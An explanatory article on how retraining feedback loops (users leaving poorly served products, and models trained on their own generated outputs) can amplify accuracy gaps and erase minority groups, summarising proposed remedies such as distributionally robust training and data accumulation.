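Many developers get new training data from the people who use their product. A company that sells a speech recogniser, for example, can retrain it every few months on its customers' recordings. If the recogniser makes more mistakes for one group, members of that group may stop using it, and the next training set will contain fewer of their recordings. The next model may then make even more mistakes for them. This is a feedback loop, in which a deployed model changes the data used to train its successor. Hashimoto and colleagues call the result "disparity amplification" and work out when it happens.

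### The update rule

In each round, the developer trains a model on data from the current users, the users meet its errors, and some of them leave. For each group,

users next round = users now × retention + newcomers

Retention is the fraction of a group's users who stay, and it falls as the group's error rises. One simple choice is retention = 1 − error rate, so if the model is wrong 20% of the time for a group, that group loses 20% of its users each round. The number of newcomers is the same in every round. A group's share of the next training set is its number of users divided by the total number of users.

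A fixed point is a set of user numbers that the rule does not change. Newcomers then exactly replace the people who leave, so

users = newcomers ÷ (1 − retention)

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and retention per round is 90% for one group and 80% for the other. The groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. The second group makes up half of the newcomers but only a third of the training data, even before its smaller share raises its error.

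A fixed point is stable if small deviations from it shrink over the following rounds, and unstable if they grow. User numbers always fluctuate a little, so a system will not stay at an unstable fixed point for long.

### Equal treatment as an unstable equilibrium

The main example is again a model that must make the same prediction for everyone, now with squared error and a true value of −1 for one group and 1 for the other. If the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and both groups have an error of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues set retention to e^(−error), so about 37% of each group stays. With 632 newcomers per group in each round, 1,000 users in each group is a fixed point, because 368 stay and 632 join.

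Now suppose chance changes the numbers to 1,010 and 990:

1. The best single prediction moves 0.01 towards the larger group's value.
2. The error falls to 0.980 for the larger group and rises to 1.020 for the smaller.
3. Retention becomes 37.5% for the larger group and 36.1% for the smaller.
4. With the newcomers added, the groups have 1,011 and 989 users.

The difference between the groups has grown from 20 to 22. It keeps growing by about 10% per round while it is small, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds. Two effects add up to this growth:

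growth factor = retention + (fall in retention per unit of error) × (response of error to share) ÷ (number of groups) = 0.37 + 0.37 × 4 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.10

A response of 4 means that raising a group's share by 0.01 lowers its error by 0.04. The growth factor exceeds 1 whenever the response is larger than 2 × (1 − 0.37) ÷ 0.37, or about 3.4, which is the form in which Hashimoto and colleagues state the condition. Since 4 is more than 3.4, equal treatment is unstable.

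As the larger group grows, the prediction approaches that group's value, so its error approaches zero and its users almost never leave. The smaller group's error approaches 4, and at that error 98% of its users leave each round. The smaller group settles at about 644 users, nearly all of them new, while the larger group keeps growing, so the smaller group's share of the data tends towards zero.

The result depends on the retention rule. The table shows what happens to a small difference between the groups under three rules.

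| Retention rule | Users who stay under equal treatment | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−error ÷ 2) | 61% | 1.21 |
| e^(−error) | 37% | 1.10 |
| e^(−error × 2) | 14% | 0.68 |

Under the last rule, equal treatment is stable because so many people leave each round that most of the data comes from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group. The loop also needs a conflict between the groups. If the model could give each group its own answer, a group's error would not depend on its share, and the growth factor would equal the retention rate, which is below 1. This calculation assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a shortage of examples could still raise a small group's error.

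### A simulation of 500 rounds

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a yes-or-no task in which each group is a cluster of points and the model separates the two answers with a straight line. A single line can work well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is no better than guessing for the other. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and the share of a group's users who stay equals the model's accuracy for that group.

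At first, the model was about equally accurate for both groups. Random fluctuations then left slightly fewer users in one group, and each new model favoured the other a little more. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, the training data contained almost no examples from that group.

The group still had users, even though its share of the total collapsed. With 1,000 newcomers per round and 50% accuracy, it would settle at 2,000 users, while a group with perfect accuracy would reach about 500,000 after 500 rounds. Much of the collapse in share therefore comes from letting the well-served group grow without limit, which no real population can do.

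### Training that needs no group labels

Group DRO would counter the loop, but it requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. The method that Hashimoto and colleagues propose requires only a guess at the size of the smallest group. It considers every way of reweighting the training examples within a set distance of the ordinary average, and minimises the highest weighted error that any of them gives. If the weights average 1, then

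distance = average over all examples of (weight − 1)²

One possible reweighting puts all the weight on a single group. If the radius, the maximum distance allowed between the reweighted and original data, is large enough to include this reweighting, the worst-case error is at least as high as that group's error. Lowering the worst-case error therefore limits the group's error too. For a group with share α of the data, Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)². If the smallest group makes up 20% of the data, the radius is (5 − 1)² = 16.

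A radius of 16 is more cautious than necessary for a group that makes up 20% of the data. Putting all the weight on that group gives each of its examples a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 0, which is a distance of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. A radius of 16 protects any group that makes up at least one seventeenth of the data, or about 6%.

The developer can avoid listing the reweightings by using an equivalent method, which sets a threshold, ignores examples whose loss is below it, and penalises the others by the square of the excess. With a threshold of 0.8, losses of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.16. The developer searches for the threshold that gives the lowest worst-case loss.

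In the simulation, this method kept accuracy at about 80% in every round. In a separate test, accuracy for the smaller group was still 75% when that group supplied only 1% of the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share stays above a chosen minimum if its error stays low enough. For example, if a group supplies 30% of newcomers and no group's retention exceeds 90%, its share stays above 20% as long as its retention is at least 85%. They acknowledge that a developer can rarely check such a condition, because it depends on how users respond to errors.

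#### A test with paid participants

To test the method on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built ten systems that suggest the next word as someone types, one for each combination of two training methods and five dialect mixes. They trained the systems on 366,361 tweets, of which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% were in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one system. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The test collected 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect.

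The researchers treated a "yes" as staying and a "no" as leaving, and used the answers to simulate later rounds. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The retention gain matters because a group that keeps 85% of its users settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%.

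This is evidence that the method can produce suggestions people prefer. It is much weaker evidence about the loop of users leaving and the model being retrained, because nobody left a product. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, and a survey answer is a poor guide to how people would respond after months of use. The results also cast doubt on the assumption that error drives satisfaction. With robust training, satisfaction was higher for African-American English than for the majority dialect, probably because workers valued completed slang more than completed common words.

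#### Outliers and wrong labels

A method that gives more weight to examples with high losses cannot distinguish a badly served group from bad examples, because mislabelled data and data planted by an attacker also produce high losses. With a radius of 16, the worst case can put all its weight on as little as 6% of the data. If a model gets 6% of its examples wrong for any reason, its worst-case error rate is 100%, which gives no information about any real group.

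Hashimoto and colleagues present this as an open problem. They also advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the examples it favours may not correspond to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

Jin, Liu and colleagues argue in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) that repeating robust training every round may never settle. In their example, the groups' values are again 1 and −1, and the model alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 for ever. This happens only because each round sets its weights from the previous model's errors, and so favours whichever group that model served worse. Minimising the worst case exactly would give 0 in the first round, and the model would stay there.

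Their alternative adds a penalty proportional to the average squared loss of the individual examples, which also needs no group labels. They prove that repeated retraining with this penalty converges if the population responds mildly enough to each new model. The penalty narrowed the gaps between groups on artificial data, credit records and handwritten digits, but in all three tests people left according to a rule the researchers had written.

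### Fairness rules applied in every round

A developer who does know the groups might impose a fairness rule on every new model to prevent the loop, but some common rules make it worse, as Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. Their analysis uses the same update rule and a model that accepts anyone whose score exceeds a cut-off.

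For example, suppose a bank checks callers' identities by voice, and the most accurate cut-off is 60 for one group and 50 for another. Without a fairness rule, the bank could use both cut-offs, and neither would depend on how many customers each group had. If a rule requires the same cut-off for everyone, the one that minimises average error moves closer to 60 as the first group's share grows. The rule therefore creates a loop in which the second group's error rises, more of its members leave, and the cut-off moves again.

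Zhang and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen under two other rules, accepting an equal proportion of each group and giving each group the same false-alarm rate. Under all three rules, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling towards a limit. The proof assumes that the scores within each group do not change. When decisions also slowly change the scores, the share can fall faster.

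If people leave because of the model's errors, requiring equal error across groups keeps each group's share of users in proportion to its share of newcomers. But equalising errors may require making the model less accurate for the group it serves better. If people leave because the model rejects them, as loan applicants might, equal error is the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues recommend finding out why people leave before choosing a fairness rule, but they leave measuring real behaviour to future work.

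Decisions can also change the people who stay. A loan may pay for training that raises a borrower's income, or it may end in default. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies that give different weights to fairness, judging each by the population it creates. It measures fairness by the burden on the worse-off group. Suppose disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point become less costly to the lender if they receive a loan than if they are rejected. Then every policy with a fairness weight below some level is worse than a fairer one for the lender, the applicants or both. An accuracy-based measure of the lender's loss can also improve because applicants have become less able to repay, so a gain for the lender need not mean that applicants are better off.

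### When users can choose between services

In the basic loop, people who leave disappear from the data, but in practice they may switch to a competitor. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyses several services that each retrain on their own users. In the stable outcomes, each group uses a single service, and overall results are better than with one model for everyone.

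Competition may not help if people choose a service for reasons other than accuracy. In the model in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a user picks a habitual favourite with probability τ and otherwise picks the service with the lowest error. If τ is at least one half, a service can end up with an arbitrarily high error on the whole population, even though a model that works well for everyone exists. The service never sees data from people who prefer its competitors, so it cannot learn to serve them. Narang and colleagues propose that services also learn from the predictions of competing models. This helped in tests on film ratings, census records and product reviews, with users' choices again simulated.

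### Evidence about real users

None of these studies followed real users through successive retrainings. The mathematical results depend on people leaving in the way the models assume, and the evidence about real behaviour covers only parts of the cycle of departure and retraining.

The most direct evidence comes from speech recognition. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. Of these, 82.8% said they repeated themselves when the technology failed to understand them, and 49.8% said they stopped using it. The share who stopped ranged from 36.1% on the Gulf Coast to 80.0% in Tucson, where only 25 people took part. They may have given up on only one task, since all the participants said they used voice technology regularly. The survey required regular use, so it excluded anyone who had quit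 for good. It also had no comparison group of speakers whom the technology serves well, so it cannot show that errors drive out one group faster than another.

The loop could also operate without anyone leaving. In Atlanta, 58.1% of participants said they changed how they spoke when the technology failed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that this makes it harder for developers to notice the failure. If a company then retrains on those recordings, its data will include these speakers but not their dialect. A company could avoid this by asking directly for voice samples, which 75.5% of participants said they would provide.

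People may also react differently to the same errors. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a voice assistant's frequent errors lowered Black participants' opinion of the technology but not white participants'. Hashimoto and colleagues use the same retention function for every group. If groups with equal error stay at different rates, their shares of users will not remain in proportion to their shares of newcomers.

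Data on language models suggest that people stay away from them, which is different from leaving. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and territories. The share was 9.9% where the main language has little text online and 21.3% elsewhere. After adjustment for income, electricity, internet access and age, the gap was 2.1 points, or about 20% of the level in the countries whose main language has little text online (plausible range 4% to 38%). Other differences between countries could account for some of this gap. In the update rule, this looks like fewer newcomers, but the estimates don't measure retention.

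When poorly served users leave, later models train on less data from their group, which should widen accuracy gaps over time. Misra and colleagues found no significant change between 2024 and 2025, though one year is a short test. Accuracy gaps between languages have meanwhile narrowed, as Claude's scores in Yoruba show. This is likely partly because developers also train language models on web text and data they buy or generate, so a language with few users can still gain training data. The feedback loop is more plausible for products whose new training data come mostly from their own users.

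Even when poorly served users leave, retraining does not always harm the smaller group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender system in which retraining made the data more representative of both groups, but much more slowly for one of them.

Companies could test for the loop by comparing error and retention across groups in their own logs, but a short trial may mislead them. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a model in which a new algorithm can keep more users during a trial but fewer in the long run. The number of users of one type grows quickly at first, which hides a slower loss among a larger type.

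## Retraining on a model's own outputs

When poorly served users leave, the mix of people who supply the training data changes. A second feedback loop arises when people post a model's outputs online and developers later collect those posts to train new models. The outputs can be labels, such as tags on photographs, or whole texts and images. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that generated content made up about 30% of the internet in 2025.

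Retraining on a model's own outputs happens repeatedly, unlike adding synthetic images once to a scarce group's data. Each new model learns from the outputs of earlier ones, so an error can grow from round to round. This can lead to a loss of quality and of rare cases, which researchers call model collapse.

### How far labels can drift

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies the case where real people supply the inputs but a model supplies some of the labels. Suppose two-thirds of the female health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate classifier labels all of them nurses. If users accept these labels when they post new photographs, more than two-thirds of the female health workers in the next training set will be labeled nurses. A model that randomly labels them nurses two-thirds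 of the time leaves the proportion unchanged.

The random model labels only 56% of the photographs correctly, compared with 67% for the other model. But it correctly identifies a third of the doctors, while the more accurate model identifies none. Minimising average error therefore lowers accuracy for the smaller group in this example, and retraining on the model's outputs then adds its errors to the training data.

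Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's labels stays close to the bias in its training data. Bias here can be any statistic, such as the fraction of people labelled female, and δ is the largest difference between the two. In each round, the developer adds m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model, then retrains on everything collected so far. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, then in every round

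drift from the human data ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Suppose that after many rounds the training data differ from the human data by b. The model's labels then differ by up to b + δ. Human examples make up a fraction h of each new batch and reduce the difference, so b settles where b = (1 − h) × (b + δ). Solving this gives the formula above for the limit, b + δ = δ ÷ h. If δ is one percentage point, the labels can drift by 2 points when half of the new examples are human-made, and by 5 points when a fifth are.

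Two image experiments show how much δ matters. The first began with 50,000 images of animals and vehicles, half of them images of dogs, and the researchers added 5,000 images in each of 90 rounds. The fraction of images that the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.3 percentage points when the model labelled half of the new images, and by 0.8 points when it labelled 80% of them. Overall accuracy improved because the training set grew tenfold.

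In the second experiment, models labelled who was doing an activity in a photograph. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female. The average was about 70%, but the first model answered "female" for 90%, and after 16 rounds the model did so for 97%. Most of the distortion therefore came from the first model, before any feedback. In activities where most labels were male, the predictions became more male. With δ at 20 points and the model labelling 80% of the new images, the formula allows a drift of up to 100 points, which excludes no possible result.

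The way a model generates text also affects how much retraining on its own outputs changes it. Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own sentences for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model drew each word at random according to its probabilities, leaving out only the least likely words, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 quotation marks per text. When it searched for the most likely sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and the search method is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

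Calibration keeps a model close to the human data, including any errors in those data. If the original labels undercount female doctors, a perfectly calibrated model retrained on its own outputs will continue to undercount them.

### Why rare cases vanish first

When a model generates the inputs too, a group can disappear from the data by chance. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, and each new training set consists of 100 examples drawn from the previous model. If two of the first 100 examples come from a rare group, the chance that the next set contains none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A model trained on that set cannot generate the group, so the loss is permanent.

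After five rounds, the chance that a group that started with 2 of the 100 examples has disappeared is a little over half. A group that started with 50 would typically still have between 39 and 61. The process is not biased against the rare group. Its expected share stays at 2%, because its share grows on average in the cases where it survives.

The risk of losing a group by chance depends on its number of examples, not its share of the data. A group with 20 examples out of 1,000, also 2%, has about a 0.2% chance of disappearing within five rounds. In a training set the size of the web, chance alone would remove only things that appear a handful of times, such as an unusual phrase in a dialect.

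A systematic preference for common outputs is more serious, because a larger dataset does not help. Suppose each model generates the rare group 20% less often than the group appears in its training data. The group's share then depends on what the developer does with the older data:

| Training data in each round | Group's share at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
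| Only the latest model's outputs | 2% | 1.60% | 0.66% | about 0% |
| All earlier data plus the latest outputs | 2% | 1.80% | 1.48% | 0.85% |
| Half new human data, half the latest outputs | 2% | 1.80% | 1.67% | 1.67% |

### Replacing data and adding to it

The first row of the table shows replacement, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs, and the second shows accumulation, in which the original data stay in the pool. Accumulation limits the effect of chance on a rare group because the group's two original examples are never removed. Each new batch also makes up a smaller part of the pool (half in the first round, a third in the second and a quarter in the third), so it can change the group's share less each time. With 100 examples per batch, the share would typically end up within about one percentage point of 2%, however many rounds follow.

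Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the corresponding results for a very simple generator, which fits a bell curve to n examples and draws new ones from it. Under replacement, the spread of the curve shrinks to zero and every output becomes the same. Under accumulation, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

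fraction kept = sin(π ÷ √n) ÷ (π ÷ √n)

With n = 100, the curve permanently keeps 98% of its variance. A developer who cannot afford to train on an ever-growing pool can train on a fixed-size sample from it, which also slows the loss of variance.

Accumulation does not correct a systematic error, as the table's second row shows. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, found a similar limit in a different setting. Analysts who predict an outcome from thousands of genes often keep only the genes most closely related to it, then fit a model to those. If each model supplies the labels for the next, the selection step can drop genes that matter, and no later model can recover them. Accumulation avoids the problem only if the pooled labels still rank the relevant genes above the others, because adding data makes the estimated ranking more precise but cannot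 correct a wrong one.

According to Zhang and Chen, keeping a fixed fraction of real labels in every round also helps, because part of the ranking then always depends on real outcomes. They did not study groups of people, but a variable that matters only for a small group would be easy to lose during retraining, since it is only weakly related to the outcome in the whole population.

### Minority groups over several generations

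*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) was among the first papers to track what happens to groups over many rounds of retraining. It tests two kinds of model chain on several datasets, including collections of face photographs. In a chain of classifiers, each classifier learns from its predecessor's labels, but the images always come from the same generator. In a chain of generators, each model learns from its predecessor's images.

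The chains of generators eventually produced mostly majority-group examples, and their mistakes built up until little of the original information remained. The classifier chains also became less fair, although only the labels changed. On the celebrity photographs, the two loops together lowered accuracy by 15% and removed the minority group entirely. Groups fared worse even when the first dataset was unbiased.

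Wyllie and colleagues simulated a remedy called algorithmic reparation, an idea from earlier work by Davis and colleagues. Its supporters argue that recorded data can reflect discrimination, so they reject the aim of treating every group's data as correct and equalising the model's performance across groups. They argue that a system should instead give more to people whom past decisions harmed, which in some cases means not using a model at all.

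The simulated version, STAR, selects the examples in each training batch so that combinations of traits, such as sex and skin tone, are adequately represented. In the experiments, this reduced the gaps that the loops caused. STAR resembles the resampling that developers do on fixed datasets, but it acts in every generation and so also changes the data that later models are trained on. It deliberately moves away from the original data, whereas Taori and Hashimoto want models to stay faithful to it.

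STAR can only select from the images that a generator still produces, so it works best before a group has disappeared. It also depends on a classifier that identifies each image's group. If that classifier is less accurate for the minority, the quotas will include some images from the wrong groups.

#### A language model trained on its own biographies

The face experiments say little about text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 English biographies with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. Their main experiment had four steps:

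1. Train the model on the human-written biographies.
2. Use the model to write a new set. In the seeded runs, it continues the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so it writes about half of the text. In the few-shot runs, it writes the whole biography after seeing three real ones.
3. Continue training the same model on the new set alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has trained on five generated sets.

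After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers measured the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. They combined these differences into one gap using a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large differences. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The human-only column comes from a control that kept training on the original biographies.

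| Further rounds of training | Gap, human text only | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Knowledge, human text only | Knowledge, seeded | Knowledge, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 |
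| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 |

Training on generated text widened the gap, but repeated training on human text did not. Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that bias grows before quality falls, so a developer who watches only the usual quality measures would miss the change. The first round supports this conclusion, since the gap in the seeded runs grew by 2.7 points while the knowledge score barely moved.

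Later rounds fit the claim less well. The seeded gap rose from 15.9 to 20.4 in the fourth round, when the knowledge score had already fallen by more than six points. In the few-shot runs, the gap peaked in the second round and then returned almost to its starting level, while the knowledge score fell to chance. Accuracy on professions also dropped, from 80.1% to 71.7%. The gap narrowed because the model had become worse overall, a case of levelling down.

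The researchers also point to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which improved throughout. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's output is easier to predict than human writing, so the improvement does not show that quality held up.

Over four further rounds, the model lost 7.6 points of general knowledge in the control, which trained on human text, and 8.3 in the seeded runs. Most of the seeded loss therefore came from repeated training on short biographies, which would make the model forget other things no matter who wrote the biographies.

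A second version of the experiment supports the claim better. Proskurina and colleagues restarted training from the same point in every round, so only the generated text carried over. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 in the seeded runs and 18.9 in the few-shot runs, and the knowledge score had fallen only to 39.1 and 37.3, respectively. In the seeded runs, however, the gap was already 17.5 after one round and then ranged from 14.2 to 18.3, which looks more like a single jump than a feedback loop.

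In the main seeded experiment, attorneys and nurses together account for about two-thirds of the increase in the total squared gap. The model's accuracy for attorneys was 20.5 points higher for men than for women at the start and 49.0 points higher at the end, because it increasingly mistook female attorneys for paralegals. For nurses, accuracy was 8.8 points higher for women at the start and 42.8 points higher at the end. Men are only about 9% of the nurses in the test data, so the model did worse for the smaller group, consistent with the stereotype that nurses are women.

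The tables give no uncertainty ranges, and some figures are unstable. For fashion models, accuracy was 21 points higher for women in the fourth round and 24 points higher for men in the fifth. Other tests of bias gave conflicting results. One score of gender stereotyping doubled in the seeded runs, but on a sentence-pair test the model preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.8% of the time at the start and 55.6% at the end. The study is evidence that the gap widens in one small model trained only on generated text, but it does not show how fast this happens in larger models trained on a mixture of human and generated data.

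### Filters with an incomplete reference

Developers often filter generated data and keep the examples that most resemble real ones. This works if the real examples cover every group, but Qiao and colleagues show that it can backfire if they don't. For example, if a clinic's reference photographs show only light skin, a filter that compares synthetic images with them will tend to discard accurate images of dark skin along with inaccurate ones.

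In the paper's bell-curve model, accumulating data across rounds normally preserves variety. But if a filter keeps only the examples nearest to a fixed target, the average moves to the target and the variance falls towards zero, roughly as a power of the number of rounds. The variance falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the accumulation row of the earlier table.

They also ran ten rounds with a diffusion model. In each round, a filter kept one in four generated images, using reference sets that each held an unbalanced subset of the real data. The table shows the distance between the generated and real images, where lower is better. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photographs of animals and vehicles, and CelebA contains faces.

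| How the images were chosen | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Nearest to the centre of the reference images | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to how the reference images vary | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Nearest to the centres of clusters of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Scored with help from all the reference sets | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On animals and vehicles, two of the three standard filters did worse than random choice. On faces, all three did better, perhaps because faces share so much structure that even a lopsided reference keeps the basic features. These scores are for all images combined, so they do not show whether faces from minority groups survived.

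The last row shows results for the researchers' own remedy, which builds a separate stand-in for each holder's real data without anyone exchanging records. It scores the generated images against every stand-in and combines the scores to choose images that suit all the holders. A faster version, with one joint stand-in for the whole population, scored 85, 69 and 75. Qiao and colleagues warn that the selection could enforce any bias that most participants share, so a group that is scarce at every hospital would gain little.

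Language filters carry a similar risk. Jarvis and colleagues argue that software for detecting generated text may remove authentic writing that looks unusual, including rare dialects and words that a community has reclaimed. They did not measure this effect, and strict filtering can also help a language with little training text, as it did for the Swahili model of Penedo and colleagues.

### Forecasting the loss

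*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) forecasts whether a rare group will survive repeated retraining, using models trained for only one generation. This avoids the heavy computation of running many generations. The training set always has the same size, here 128 examples, including a fixed number of new real ones. The researchers measure how a model responds to different numbers of rare examples, calculate how likely each number is in the next training set, and repeat the calculation for six rounds.

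The test used small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare class at 20% and T-shirts as the common one. A run counted as a failure if typical bags, meaning those a classifier recognised most clearly, fell below half of their normal share.

| Real images among the 128 | Random changes to the generated images | Forecast failures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 35.0% | 42.2% |
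| 72 | No | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| 112 | Yes | 10.3% | 7.8% |

The average error was about three percentage points. In tests on simpler data, the method worked for nine of ten kinds of generator. It failed, with an average error of 16 points, for one whose outputs kept drifting in a way that was not visible in a single generation.

The same experiments show that checking only a group's share of the data can miss a loss of typical examples. With 72 real images and random changes, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their normal share. Altered T-shirts were moving into the bag category while real-looking bags were moving away from its centre.

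### What this means for current training

The most dramatic results come from replacing human data with generated data, but companies that train large models do not normally discard their human-written data. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers consider replacement unrealistic, and they describe narrower models as a likelier danger than models that produce gibberish. The sensible default is to keep human data from every group permanently and add generated data to it.

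Even when a training set is mostly human-written, the groups with the smallest share of human data can be the most exposed to drift. If 30% of new text is generated, Taori and Hashimoto's formula limits drift to about 1.4 times the calibration error. If the same reasoning applies within a single language, and machine translation supplies 80% of that language's new text, the limit rises to 5 times the calibration error.

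Replacing the missing human text is also hardest for these communities. In a theoretical model by Jarvis and colleagues, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many examples when all the data is real, and a hundred times as many when 10% is synthetic. These figures depend on assumptions about the quality of the synthetic data, so they indicate the direction of the effect more than its size.

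Developers can reduce the risk by recording where text came from. Taori and Hashimoto note that Google researchers watermarked their system's translations so that the system would not be trained on them.

Training on generated text has not stopped progress so far for languages with little training text. Claude's scores in Yoruba rose sharply while generated text was spreading across the web. But multiple-choice scores would not show whether a model's writing had become less varied, and companies do not publish how much of their training text in each language is generated.
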